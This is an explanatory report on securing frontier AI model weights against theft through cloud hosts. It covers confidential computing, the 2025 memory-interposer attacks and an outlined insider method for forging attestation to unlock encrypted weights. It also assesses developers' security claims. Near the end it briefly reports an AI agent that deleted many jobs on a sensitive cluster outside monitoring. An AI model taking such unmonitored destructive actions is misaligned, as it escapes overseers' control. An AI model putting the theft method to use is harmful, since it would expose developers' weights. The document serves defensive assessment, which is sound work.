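| Dedicated site run by a provider | Other customers' machines and visitors | Provider's staff and remote management | Nearly everything, if the contract allows it |
| Own data centre | The provider | Equipment makers, contractors and the developer's own staff | Everything the developer owns |

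### Dedicated hosts and bare metal

On a dedicated host, the provider reserves a physical machine for one customer but still runs its own hypervisor on it. This protects against other customers using an escape like Januscape, but not against an intruder who reaches the hypervisor through the provider's management systems.

Bare-metal servers come without the provider's hypervisor. Larkfield could rent them, for example from Lambda, one of Anthropic's smaller hosting providers, and install its own hypervisor. It could then give its testers control of one host and see how far they got. But its own engineers would have to patch all forty GPU servers whenever someone published a new hypervisor flaw.

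The provider can still restart a bare-metal machine or replace its software remotely through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer on the motherboard. Lambda also puts a network processor in each machine and blocks the customer's operating system from accessing it. This protects Lambda's network from its customers, but it stops customers from inspecting a processor that handles their traffic.

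Malicious firmware is a particular worry on machines that pass from one customer to the next, and security programs in the operating system may not detect it. *Building Trusted AI Infrastructure* (Garland, 2026) describes a demonstration by NVIDIA and the security company Eclypsium of how compromised infrastructure could affect a model's reasoning without being detected by ordinary security tools. Eclypsium sells protection against such attacks, so it has an interest in the result.

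Lambda's customers can check for some of this themselves. Each machine has a TPM, a chip that records a fingerprint of each piece of software as the machine starts and can sign the record. Larkfield could refuse to send weights to any machine whose record differs from the one it expects. This works only if Larkfield knows the correct fingerprints and nobody has tampered with the code that takes the first one.

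### Keys held outside the provider

Larkfield keeps its master key in AWS's key service, so an intruder there might unlock the weights without leaving a trace that Larkfield could see. Larkfield could instead keep the master key in hardware on its own premises. Each time a server needed the weights, the request to unlock the file key would go to that hardware, which would apply Larkfield's rules and record the request. If Larkfield suspected a theft, it could switch the hardware off, and nobody could unlock any more file keys.

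CoreWeave announced an arrangement like this in October 2026. Customers can use keys from their own hardware or from another cloud, and can require CoreWeave's support staff to ask before accessing their machines. Chen Goldberg, a CoreWeave executive, said that security "cannot rest on a provider's promises about its own behavior". But until someone outside the company has tested the system, customers are still relying on CoreWeave's promise that it works as described.

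An outside key protects the weights only in storage, because the GPU servers still have to hold them decrypted. If the storage service does the decrypting, it also handles the file key. Larkfield can avoid this by encrypting the files before uploading them.

Larkfield would be free to attack the key hardware and the office around it. It would also have to keep the hardware running day and night, because a server that restarted while the hardware was down couldn't load the model.

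### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing addresses the moment when the weights are decrypted. Its purpose is to separate three roles, as Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, explains: the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip's maker secures it, and the customer controls the data. Larkfield could use it as follows:

1. Larkfield encrypts the weights and uploads only the encrypted files. It holds the decryption key in a key service that it runs outside AWS.
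2. A server starts a confidential virtual machine. The processor creates a new key for this machine's memory and keeps it from the hypervisor. It encrypts data on the way out to the memory chips and decrypts it on the way back.
3. The processor calculates a fingerprint of the software loaded into the virtual machine. Any change to the software would produce a different fingerprint.
4. The processor signs a statement containing the fingerprint, using a key that its manufacturer vouches for. The GPU signs a similar statement with a private key that NVIDIA built into it at the factory. This step is called attestation.
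5. Larkfield's key service checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with the one Larkfield expects.
6. If everything matches, the key service sends the decryption key over an encrypted connection that ends inside the virtual machine. Otherwise it sends nothing.
7. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, then encrypts them again for the trip to the GPU.

In NVIDIA's reference design for confidential virtual machines, the company that owns the model likewise holds the keys and releases them only after attestation.

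An AWS administrator who altered Larkfield's program to send the weights elsewhere would change the fingerprint and get no key. But attestation identifies the software without showing that it is safe. If a thief slipped a malicious change through Larkfield's build system, Larkfield would calculate the approved fingerprint from the altered program. Confidential computing also doesn't stop someone who exploits a flaw in Larkfield's public service and takes control from inside the virtual machine. Larkfield still has to test both its build system and its public service.

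### What NVIDIA's version covers

The processor's protection doesn't extend to a GPU, so NVIDIA built its own version, which works only alongside Intel's or AMD's. NVIDIA's version encrypts the link between processor and GPU. On NVIDIA's current HGX B200 and B300 servers, it covers up to eight GPUs and encrypts the traffic between them, according to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*. In NVIDIA's next generation, Rubin, it covers a rack of 72 GPUs, VentureBeat reports.

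The GPU does not encrypt the weights in its own memory. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights from thieves, explains that encryption would slow down every calculation, so the GPU instead controls which programs may read this memory. The memory sits in the same sealed package as the GPU. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that NVIDIA does not claim to prevent physical probing of the memory, and that an attempt would be difficult and would probably ruin the chip.

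Gu and colleagues, at IBM and Ohio State University, also found the system hard to inspect. NVIDIA publishes only outlines of how the GPU's security processors work, and most of their software is closed, so the researchers had to work out what each processor does by intercepting messages and reading patents. They tested a single GPU, an earlier-generation H100, because their machine could not yet use the protection on several GPUs at once.

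A developer that adopts confidential computing therefore depends less on its cloud provider and more on Intel or AMD and on NVIDIA, whose designs it can't fully examine either. But it can buy the same model of server and, without any cloud provider's permission, attack the protections in its own laboratory for as long as it likes, with the access a hostile operator would have. What it learns about a chip applies to every cloud that uses that chip, while a test of AWS's own hypervisor would cover only AWS.

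NVIDIA's protection also covers only NVIDIA's GPUs. Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's and Google's processors as well, so it would need separate evidence for those copies of its weights.

In October 2026, NVIDIA announced Confidential Bare Metal, which is meant to let frontier model developers run their models on dedicated bare-metal servers in other companies' clouds, according to Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). CoreWeave plans to offer confidential computing on some bare-metal machines first. Outsiders have had little time to examine either.

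### The cost in speed

NVIDIA measured how much confidential computing slows a server with its Blackwell Ultra GPUs. When the server ran a large open model for 4 to 256 simultaneous requests, it produced 1.0% to 7.5% less text with confidential computing switched on.

Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, got similar results on a different server but also found much larger losses. They work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, so both sets of figures come from interested parties.

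| Work on NVIDIA B200 GPUs | Loss of speed |
|---|---|
| Answering users, well configured | 1–3% |
| Answering users with short replies (256 tokens) | 14% |
| Answering users, standard software on one GPU | 35–39% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13%, and more with one number format |

The GPU calculates as fast with protection as without it, and the delay comes from encrypting messages to and from it. Asad and Grunseid found that giving the GPU one instruction took 3.45 microseconds without protection and 15.7 with it. Their test program sent about 181 instructions per step, and protection made each step take 2.4 times as long. When they bundled the instructions, a protected step took 4% longer than an unprotected one.

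For Larkfield, a 3% loss would mean renting two more GPU servers to serve the same number of users (40 / 0.97 ≈ 41.2). A 35% loss would mean renting 22 more (40 / 0.65 ≈ 61.5), so it would be worth fixing the software first.

Asad and Grunseid measured training on only one server. The largest models train on thousands of servers, which normally copy data straight from GPU memory to the network card. NVIDIA's protection blocks this direct copying, so the data has to pass through the CPUs. Asad and Grunseid did not measure the delay this causes, and a developer should measure it before relying on this protection for a large training run.

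### The physical attacks of 2025

In 2025, academic teams published three attacks on the processor side of this protection. All three use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot.

| Attack | Researchers | Memory type | Equipment | What the attacker gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | KU Leuven and Birmingham | DDR4 | Home-made interposer, under €50 | Power to read and change memory that Intel's SGX protects |
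| WireTap | Georgia Tech and Purdue | DDR4 | Interposer and a logic analyser, which records electrical signals; up to about $1,000 | Intel attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Georgia Tech, Purdue and a private company | DDR5, used in newer servers | Second-hand parts, under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; signing keys from inside an AMD confidential virtual machine |

SGX, Intel's older technology, protects a single program. TEE.fail also defeated Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, and the latest version of AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP.

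WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the fact that these processors always encrypt the same data at the same memory address into the same scrambled text. An attacker who watches the memory while the processor signs something can build a dictionary that matches scrambled values to real ones, then use it to work out the signing key. Battering RAM instead misdirects the processor's memory requests so the attacker can reach protected data through another address. In comments reported by The Hacker News (2025), the WireTap team called the two approaches complementary, since theirs mainly exposes data and Battering RAM mainly tampers with it.

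Earlier research had put the cost of this sort of equipment at about $170,000. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) built theirs with tweezers and a soldering iron. They also had to alter the server's operating system to route the data they wanted through the one memory module they were monitoring. Schneier says the attack takes about three minutes. The attack worked on an Intel machine that Intel's own checks showed was fully up to date.

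None of the teams stole a model's weights, but TEE.fail suggests how a dishonest person at the data centre might:

1. The thief takes one of the provider's servers out of service, supposedly for repair, and extracts its attestation key.
2. The thief copies Larkfield's encrypted files from the storage service.
3. On an unprotected machine, the thief starts Larkfield's own software and signs a false statement that the machine is protected. Chuang and colleagues showed that they could also pass off a GPU statement from another computer as their own.
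4. Larkfield's key service finds valid signatures and the right fingerprint, and releases the decryption key.

The thief never has to read terabytes of weights through the interposer, because a single forged statement unlocks the files.

The chip makers consider these attacks outside the protection their products promise. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for TEE.fail. Intel (2025) kept this position when researchers extended the attack to its newer processors. Keysight (2025), which makes electronic test equipment, says the chip makers had excluded physical attacks from the start. Chuang and colleagues concluded that users of the technology "must ensure they trust their cloud".

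This position is reasonable for a customer worried only about remote hackers. It is much less help to a developer worried about its host, because whoever operates the building can open the servers, and the provider often also controls the operating system beneath the virtual machines. A landlord's technician might have physical access to a server without controlling its operating system, but as the repair scenario shows, someone alone with a server can start it with any operating system they like.

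Even so, confidential computing can remove much of the risk. Larkfield's invented figure for *q*, the chance of theft through the provider layers in a year, is 5%. If Larkfield thought that remote intruders accounted for 4 of those 5 points, and that confidential computing would stop three in four of them, *q* would fall to 2%. Half of the remaining risk would come from attacks that require someone in the building.

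### Fixes, and newer flaws

Software updates can't fix the weakness behind these attacks in existing machines. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has said it can't change the memory encryption through an update, and the Battering RAM researchers told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update would stop their attack. AMD's newest processors hide encrypted memory from a hostile hypervisor, but TEE.fail got around that by reading it from the memory slot.

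Customers can instead be stricter about which machines they accept. A key service that accepts any genuine Intel processor would accept one that a thief bought second-hand and attacked at home. Larkfield could accept only the processors in its own forty servers, so the thief would have to get at one of those. Some blockchain projects have begun checking that a machine sits in a known data centre, and *Proof of Cloud* (2025) develops this approach for confidential virtual machines. This check stops a thief with a second-hand server, but not the data centre's own staff.

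Larkfield can also monitor how often its key service releases the key. With forty servers, a forty-first request would be suspicious, as would a repeat request from a server without an explained restart. Larkfield could require an employee to approve each repeat request.

Some attacks don't need physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only way to extract the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors, first sold in 2021, derive their attestation keys. Larkfield could leave Milan machines off its list of accepted processors. Gu and colleagues also cite a long series of flaws in Intel's and AMD's protections, which the makers have to fix with updates. The provider usually installs these updates on rented machines, so Larkfield's key service should reject processors with outdated firmware.

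### Limits on how fast data can leave

All the options so far try to stop a thief from reading the weights. If they fail, a limit on outgoing data gives the developer time to react. One terabyte takes about nine days to leave through a channel capped at 10 megabits a second.

The cap has to apply to all the servers together. If Larkfield capped each of its forty servers separately at 10 megabits per second, a thief who controlled all of them could send a different fortieth of the file from each and copy one terabyte in about five and a half hours.

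A business that sells text could work within a total that low, because text takes up little space. In Asad and Grunseid's heaviest test, a server with eight GPUs produced about 6,000 tokens a second without confidential computing. At roughly four bytes a token, that is 0.2 megabits a second, so forty such servers would send less than 8 megabits a second in total. Each piece of a reply also travels with addresses and formatting that can take up far more space than the text, but the developer could add these on separate machines that are outside the cap and never hold the weights. Images and video take up much more space, so a company that sells those would have to set a higher cap and accept less time to react.

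Training and backups are harder to fit under a cap because they involve moving whole copies of the weights, sometimes to another provider. The developer needs an exception for those transfers, and a thief will look for it. The exception should require two people's approval and allow transfers to only one destination at a time.

How much the cap is worth depends on who can change it:

- **Software on the server:** anyone who takes control of the server can remove the cap.
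- **The provider's network settings:** the developer's administrators control the cap, but so does anyone who controls the provider's control plane. Traffic on the provider's management network may not pass through it at all.
- **A separate device on the cables leaving the servers:** whoever owns the device and can physically reach it controls the cap.

The third arrangement is the strongest, but only if the cables run through a space that the developer controls. A tenant with forty servers scattered through AWS's buildings is unlikely to get such a space. A cap on a cable would not stop somebody from carrying out the disks, so a developer has to rely on encryption and guards at the door to protect against that.

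### A dedicated site run by a provider

A provider can run a whole site for one very large AI developer, as Oracle does for OpenAI in Abilene. No other customer has machines or visitors there, and the provider can give the developer a list of everyone who may enter. The developer may also be able to put its own device on the outgoing cables.

If the provider's engineers administer the site from the same corporate network as all their other sites, an intruder who broke into that network, as Storm-0558 did at Microsoft, might reach the machines without entering the building. If the site has its own control plane, the two companies can agree to test it with simulated attacks without endangering anyone else.

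The US government is encouraging American companies to build data centres in partner countries, where local staff or the host state might try to gain access to the weights. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, a 2026 essay by elsiejang1, argues that a model is only as secure as the least secure site that holds it. A developer can respond by sending abroad only models it could tolerate losing.

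Google has gone further and placed its weights in its customers' own data centres. Under an arrangement announced in 2025, businesses can run Gemini models there on NVIDIA servers, and NVIDIA's confidential computing is supposed to keep them from copying the model, according to IT-Online's *Nvidia brings agentic AI reasoning to Google Cloud* (2025). A dishonest customer would have the kind of physical access that the chip makers exclude from their security promises. Google would therefore be relying on its choice of customers and its contracts with them, as well as on the chips.

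### Owning the data centre

A developer with its own data centre can let testers phish its technicians, climb the fence and start from a compromised hypervisor, with no time limit, and it can see every result. It also controls who has physical access to the servers, a risk that confidential computing leaves open. It may still need help from chip and circuit-board makers to examine their firmware.

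The first argument against owning is that large cloud providers are good at security. They employ guards, firmware engineers and red teamers, and they learn from attempted attacks on thousands of customers. Some of their best protections aren't for sale, such as the custom Nitro hardware beneath AWS's virtual machines. A developer that left the cloud would have to hire people to replace all this, and even the Pentagon struggles to find enough skilled testers.

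Renting also divides power between two companies. With an outside key and confidential computing, the provider's technician can touch the server but doesn't have the key, while the developer's engineer has access to the key but can't enter the building. If one company employs both people, a single dishonest manager might arrange access to both the server and the key. A company that owns its servers can restore some of this division by hiring an outside firm to run the building or by having the two teams report to different executives.

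The right to test also takes time to make a developer's weights safer. In an invented example, a provider's layers carry a 5% risk of theft each year, and the developer's new site starts at 12% because its staff are still learning. If testing and repairs cut the site's risk by a third every year, it falls to 8%, then 5.3%, then 3.6%, so the site first becomes safer than the provider's layers in its fourth year. The site's total risk since opening would not fall below the provider's until the seventh year, when the chance of at least one theft would be about 30% either way. A developer that hired an experienced team might start much lower. But on these numbers, a company that expects its weights to lose their value in two years has little to gain in security from building its own site.

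The owner can estimate its risk better than a tenant can, because it can measure what the tenant has to guess. If the provider's true figure were 15% rather than 5%, a tenant might never find out. At 15%, the owner in the example would have been safer from the first year.

A developer can use different arrangements for different copies. It could train and store its newest, unreleased model in a small building of its own, where few people need access, and rent machines for the models it sells to the public. The hard decision comes when it releases the new model, because meeting demand may then require placing copies in buildings it has never been allowed to test.

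## Assessing a developer's claim that its weights are secure

A developer that places its newest model in buildings it has never tested still has to tell customers, investors and governments how well it protects the weights. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists 11 published company policies that cover weight security. These policies are hard to compare because a company can truthfully call its weights secure when it means only secure against criminals, while a reader may assume it means secure against spies.

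### What developers claim

Anthropic gives an unusually precise account. It ranks its protections on its own scale of AI Safety Levels, and it brought in the third level, ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4, as described in Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In its Risk Report of February 2026, Anthropic says these safeguards aim to make the weights "highly protected against most attackers' attempts" at theft. It means cybercriminal groups, hacktivists, corporate spies and unsophisticated insiders. It excludes three groups:

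- state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new chains of attack or a compromised employee;
- about ten non-state groups with state-level resources that can build attacks from previously unknown flaws;
- "sophisticated insiders", whom it defines as insiders who have continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access.

The last definition depends on access, not skill. A junior engineer who can request an hour's access to the right server counts as sophisticated, so the claim excludes the employees with the most direct access to the weights. Until 14 May 2025, the policy excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", according to Anthropic's version history (2026). Anthropic widened the exclusion in the same month that it activated ASL-3.

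Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) kept these limits. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's commentary, Anthropic wrote that no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop state hackers who use new chains of unknown flaws. It expects the problem to get harder, partly because its new computing capacity comes from providers whose security maturity varies, and expects theft to become more tempting as it blocks cheaper ways of copying a model, such as distillation. Both reports list ten controls, including limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for access to the weights. In August, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten without saying which six, so a reader can't tell whether, for instance, the limit on outgoing data applies to every server.

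Anthropic's February appendix on weight security barely mentions cloud providers. It lists "cloud infrastructure compromise" among the six categories of attack Anthropic considered, and some of the controls it describes restrict how Anthropic's own employees use the cloud, such as hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts. It doesn't mention the providers' employees. It also describes no outside attack on Anthropic's protections, though there may have been one. In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan to hire outside red teams, simulate insider attacks, test security at its premises and plant fake weights as bait. An assessor can ask which of these tests took place and whether any included a provider's systems.

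OpenAI's position is harder to establish because its policy is changing. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that the company was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards its more dangerous models need, so anyone quoting the framework should give the version. In November, OpenAI announced a "security sprint" in which researchers from an outside firm, Cathedral, would use OpenAI's models to "challenge our defenses". "Our defenses" could mean anything from the company's laptops to the machines it rents from Oracle.

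The 2025 versions of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend a RAND security level for each dangerous capability that a model might acquire. RAND defines each level by the kind of attacker it should stop, so the recommendation makes clear which attackers Google has in mind, but it is a target and doesn't show that Google has reached that level. Google also owns data centres, so it can't blame a landlord's rules if a layer there hasn't been independently tested. Any claim that its weights are secure would also have to cover the copies of Gemini that run in customers' buildings, where Google has much less control.

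Meta, which also owns data centres, made a vaguer promise in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2025). It said it would protect its most dangerous class of model against theft as far as was technically feasible and commercially practicable. Outsiders cannot check whether Meta has kept this promise, because Meta decides what is practicable.

### A reported rating for two companies

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed both Anthropic and OpenAI at or below SL3 on RAND's scale. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers* attributes the rating to two people familiar with the matter and says Reuters couldn't verify it. Gupta, in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, quotes two former US officials by name. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies "could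 do a lot more" on cybersecurity. Only Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, addressed the RAND level, saying they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3".

The rating adds little to what we know about Anthropic's defenses against states, because the company had already said it couldn't stop them. It matters more for the attackers Anthropic does claim to stop. Gupta takes the rating to suggest that current protections can deter cybercriminals and other non-state attackers, but RAND doesn't expect a system to stop crime syndicates and industrial spies until it reaches SL3, and a company just below that level has reached only SL2. If the reviews are right, Anthropic may be falling short of its own, narrower claim. Neither press account identifies the reviewers or describes what they examined, so the rating is a reason to ask questions but can't settle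 them.

### The distance from RAND's advice on states

RAND advised developers to hire outside red teams that realistically imitate the attackers they expect, and to gather all copies of the weights onto a few closely monitored systems. For SL5, it called for completely isolated networks for training and research, and physical limits on how fast data can leave. The table compares this advice with Anthropic's February 2026 report.

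| RAND's advice | What Anthropic described |
|---|---|
| Outside red teams that imitate the expected attacker, with repeated attempts to extract the weights at SL4 | No such test in the weight-security appendix |
| Few systems holding copies | Opus 4.6 available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic's own service |
| Fewer people able to reach the weights | A second employee must approve each request |
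| Physical limits on outgoing data at SL5 | Limits set in the network |
| Isolated networks at SL5 | Separation between more and less sensitive systems |

Anthropic doesn't claim to meet SL4 or SL5, so it hasn't failed a test here. The table shows why a company can't reach those levels just by adding similar controls. Selling a model through several clouds conflicts with keeping it in a few places. Rosen told the Financial Times that defending against a state would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, tightening supply chains and limiting employees' access, and that this could slow the development of new models. A developer is therefore more likely to make a credible claim of security against states for an unreleased model than for one it sells to the public.

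### Working through a real claim

An assessor can check a claim in five steps: specify the attacker, list the layers that hold each copy of the weights, attach the best evidence to each layer, mark the layers that no independent party has attacked, and write the strongest conclusion the evidence supports. Anthropic's February 2026 claim about Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, is a good example.

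#### The attacker

If the assessor's client is worried about a Chinese intelligence agency, there is little left to assess, because Anthropic's public security claim excludes that attacker. No AWS certificate can extend the claim to cover it, though the client can still ask for private evidence.

Anthropic's claim covers criminal gangs, so the assessor continues the assessment. A dishonest administrator at a cloud provider, perhaps one who wants to sell the weights to a rival, is harder to classify. If "insider" includes the provider's staff, the claim excludes this administrator, who has continuing access to a machine that processes the weights. If it means only Anthropic's own staff, the administrator is an ordinary corporate spy, whom the claim covers.

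*Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an essay published online, takes the second reading. Its argument is that a company's weights can be no safer than its compute providers make them. Since Anthropic promised to withstand corporate espionage, the promise should include espionage by the companies that host its weights, and the essay judges that Anthropic probably couldn't withstand it. ("RSP" stands for Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's main safety policy.)

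The general point is mostly right, although confidential computing can make it much harder for a host to read the weights. The charge that Anthropic broke its promise is less certain, because it depends on what "insider" means and on an estimate of what the hosts' spies could do. An assessor should ask Anthropic whether a provider's administrator counts as an insider. If not, Anthropic needs evidence about the administrators at every host.

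#### The copies and their layers

Anthropic served Opus 4.6 through Amazon's Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI, Microsoft's Azure and its own service. An assessor needs a separate list of layers for each host, and Anthropic's own service may run on machines from several other hosts. A thief needs only one copy of the weights, so a good result at one host doesn't make up for a bad one at another.

With invented figures, suppose that four hosts each carry a 2% chance of theft through their layers in a year, and that the four risks are independent. The chance of at least one theft is:

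1 − 0.98⁴ ≈ 0.078

If one of the four is a new company with a 10% risk, the total becomes:

1 − 0.98³ × 0.90 ≈ 0.153

Changing one host nearly doubles the total, so an assessor with little time should start with the host that has published the least, even if it holds only a small share of the servers.

The February report also includes Claude Gov, a set of models adapted for US national security work that run in AWS's Secret and Top Secret clouds. They are based on models no more capable than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so the claim about Opus 4.6 does not cover them. They do show that testing rights can vary between copies of a developer's models. If the Pentagon is the customer, section 1553 may entitle it to run test attacks on the infrastructure that Claude Gov runs on, which Anthropic's commercial customers may not do.

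#### The evidence for one host

The table covers the copy of Opus 4.6 at AWS. There is more public evidence about AWS than about most hosts. The table leaves out anything AWS may have shown Anthropic privately.

| Layer | Best public evidence | Independent attack |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's accounts, staff and devices | Anthropic's list of ten controls | None described with the list; outside red teams planned in 2024 |
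| AWS's control plane and key service | US government approval of some AWS services | Assessors had set routes to attack under the 2022 rules; results not public |
| Hypervisor | NCC Group's review of the Nitro design | Amsterdam researchers failed to read other customers' data, with one attack on older processors |
| Firmware and AI chips | AWS's account of its design | No public result |
| AWS's staff | A promise in the service terms | Assessors phished administrators under the 2022 rules; results not public |
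| Building | Audit reports and certificates | No public result |

The final report should keep the phrase "no public result" because the assessor doesn't know whether a test took place. Writing "untested" could be unfair to AWS, and writing "no issues found" could give it undeserved credit.

The tenancy row is the easiest for Anthropic to improve, because it needs nobody's permission to publish a summary of an attack on its own accounts. The summary would have to leave out some details, but it could include the testers' starting point, how many weeks they had, and whether they reached a decoy.

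#### The strongest sentence

For the criminal gang, the assessor could write:

As of February 2026, Anthropic had designed its protections to stop most criminals, hacktivists and corporate spies from stealing Opus 4.6's weights, but its account of those protections did not describe any independent attempt to breach them.

For the intelligence agency, the sentence is shorter: "Anthropic does not claim that Opus 4.6 is safe from this attacker."

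The wording "had designed its protections to stop" is deliberate. Anthropic writes that its safeguards "aim" to protect the weights, and an assessor who shortened this to "the weights are protected" would report a goal as a result. The date also matters because Anthropic has signed contracts with new hosts since February, so a description of its hosting then may be out of date.

A second assessor with access to confidential reports might draw a stronger conclusion. That assessor should name the layers the reports cover, so that readers without access know which part of the claim rests on private evidence.

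### Common errors

Anthropic says it has "attempted to broadly align" its programme with SOC 2 Type 2 and two ISO standards. Aligning with a standard is weaker than being certified to it, and neither involves anyone trying to steal the weights, so neither can replace a test attack.

An assessor needs to know the scope of a test before accepting "externally red-teamed" as evidence that weights are secure. In AI, red-teaming often means trying to make a model give harmful answers, which has nothing to do with stealing its weights. Even when the target is a company's security, the scope may be narrow. The blogger who read Anthropic's August report notes that a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the company's system for monitoring its internal use of AI and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has fixed. This was a useful test with a clear target, and an assessor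 can count it as evidence about the monitoring system, but not about the security of the weights. OpenAI's sprint with Cathedral can't count as evidence about any layer until OpenAI says what the researchers attacked.

**Citing a tenancy test as evidence of security against states.** Suppose Larkfield hires a good firm, which spends a month in its AWS accounts and fails to copy the decoy. Larkfield then announces that its weights meet SL4, a level meant to stop states. The test doesn't support that claim, because the testers stopped at the hypervisor and a state wouldn't. Larkfield can fairly say that a skilled team failed to get the weights through its tenancy, and it should give the date of the test.

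Anthropic's ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names. RAND expects SL3 to stop insiders such as disgruntled employees, while ASL-3 does not cover insiders who can get access to systems that process the weights. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 in full without meeting SL3.

**A listed control may not work everywhere.** In its August report, Anthropic described an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a cluster with very sensitive resources. The company's automated monitoring didn't cover that agent, and staff found out only because the jobs were gone. That monitoring is separate from the security logging that protects the weights, but an assessor can still ask which machines and people each of the ten listed controls misses.

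Anthropic lists the attackers it excludes, and this candour makes it easier to criticise than a company that publishes one vague sentence. An assessor who marks Anthropic down for its exclusions should give the vaguer company no credit against the same attackers.

### What auditors may demand

New rules on AI auditing may not reveal much about the security of the providers' layers, because an auditor who checks a company against its own safety framework can only be as demanding as that framework. If the framework excludes attacks by states, the company can pass the audit without any defence against them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that lawmakers increasingly treat these frameworks as a way to hold companies to account. The study scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria, drawn partly from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median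 score was 18%.

The EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers that sign its safety and security chapter to state which attackers their protections should stop. It includes independent reviews and red-teaming among the ways to check those protections. These duties fall on the developer. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have also signed the code, but as developers of their own models. If Anthropic hired an auditor to meet its duties under the code, the auditor would have no more right to attack AWS's hypervisor than Anthropic has.

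Illinois's SB 315 also concerns AI developers and has the same limit. To remove that limit, a law would have to either require developers to obtain testing rights in their hosting contracts, as section 1553 and DORA do for other customers, or give a regulator power over the hosts themselves.

The White House accord of September 2026 is an even weaker source of rights because it is voluntary. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) names the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, and reports that the accord covers internal controls and outside auditors. Google, which hosts other developers' models, could choose to open its cloud to their auditors, but the accord can't force it to. Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle aren't signatories.

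Companies are also voluntarily inviting outside review. Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has called for independent evaluators to have access to developers' internal systems. Those systems end at the boundary of the developer's cloud tenancy, and only the cloud provider can give an evaluator access beyond it.

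An auditor without that right can still ask the developer for the current list of hosts and copies, the testing clause in each hosting contract, the providers' confidential reports, and the unredacted caveats on the ten controls. The auditor can also check whether anyone at the developer has read those reports, which Pentagon officials had not always done. If a contract has no testing clause, the auditor can record whether the developer asked for one and how the provider replied.
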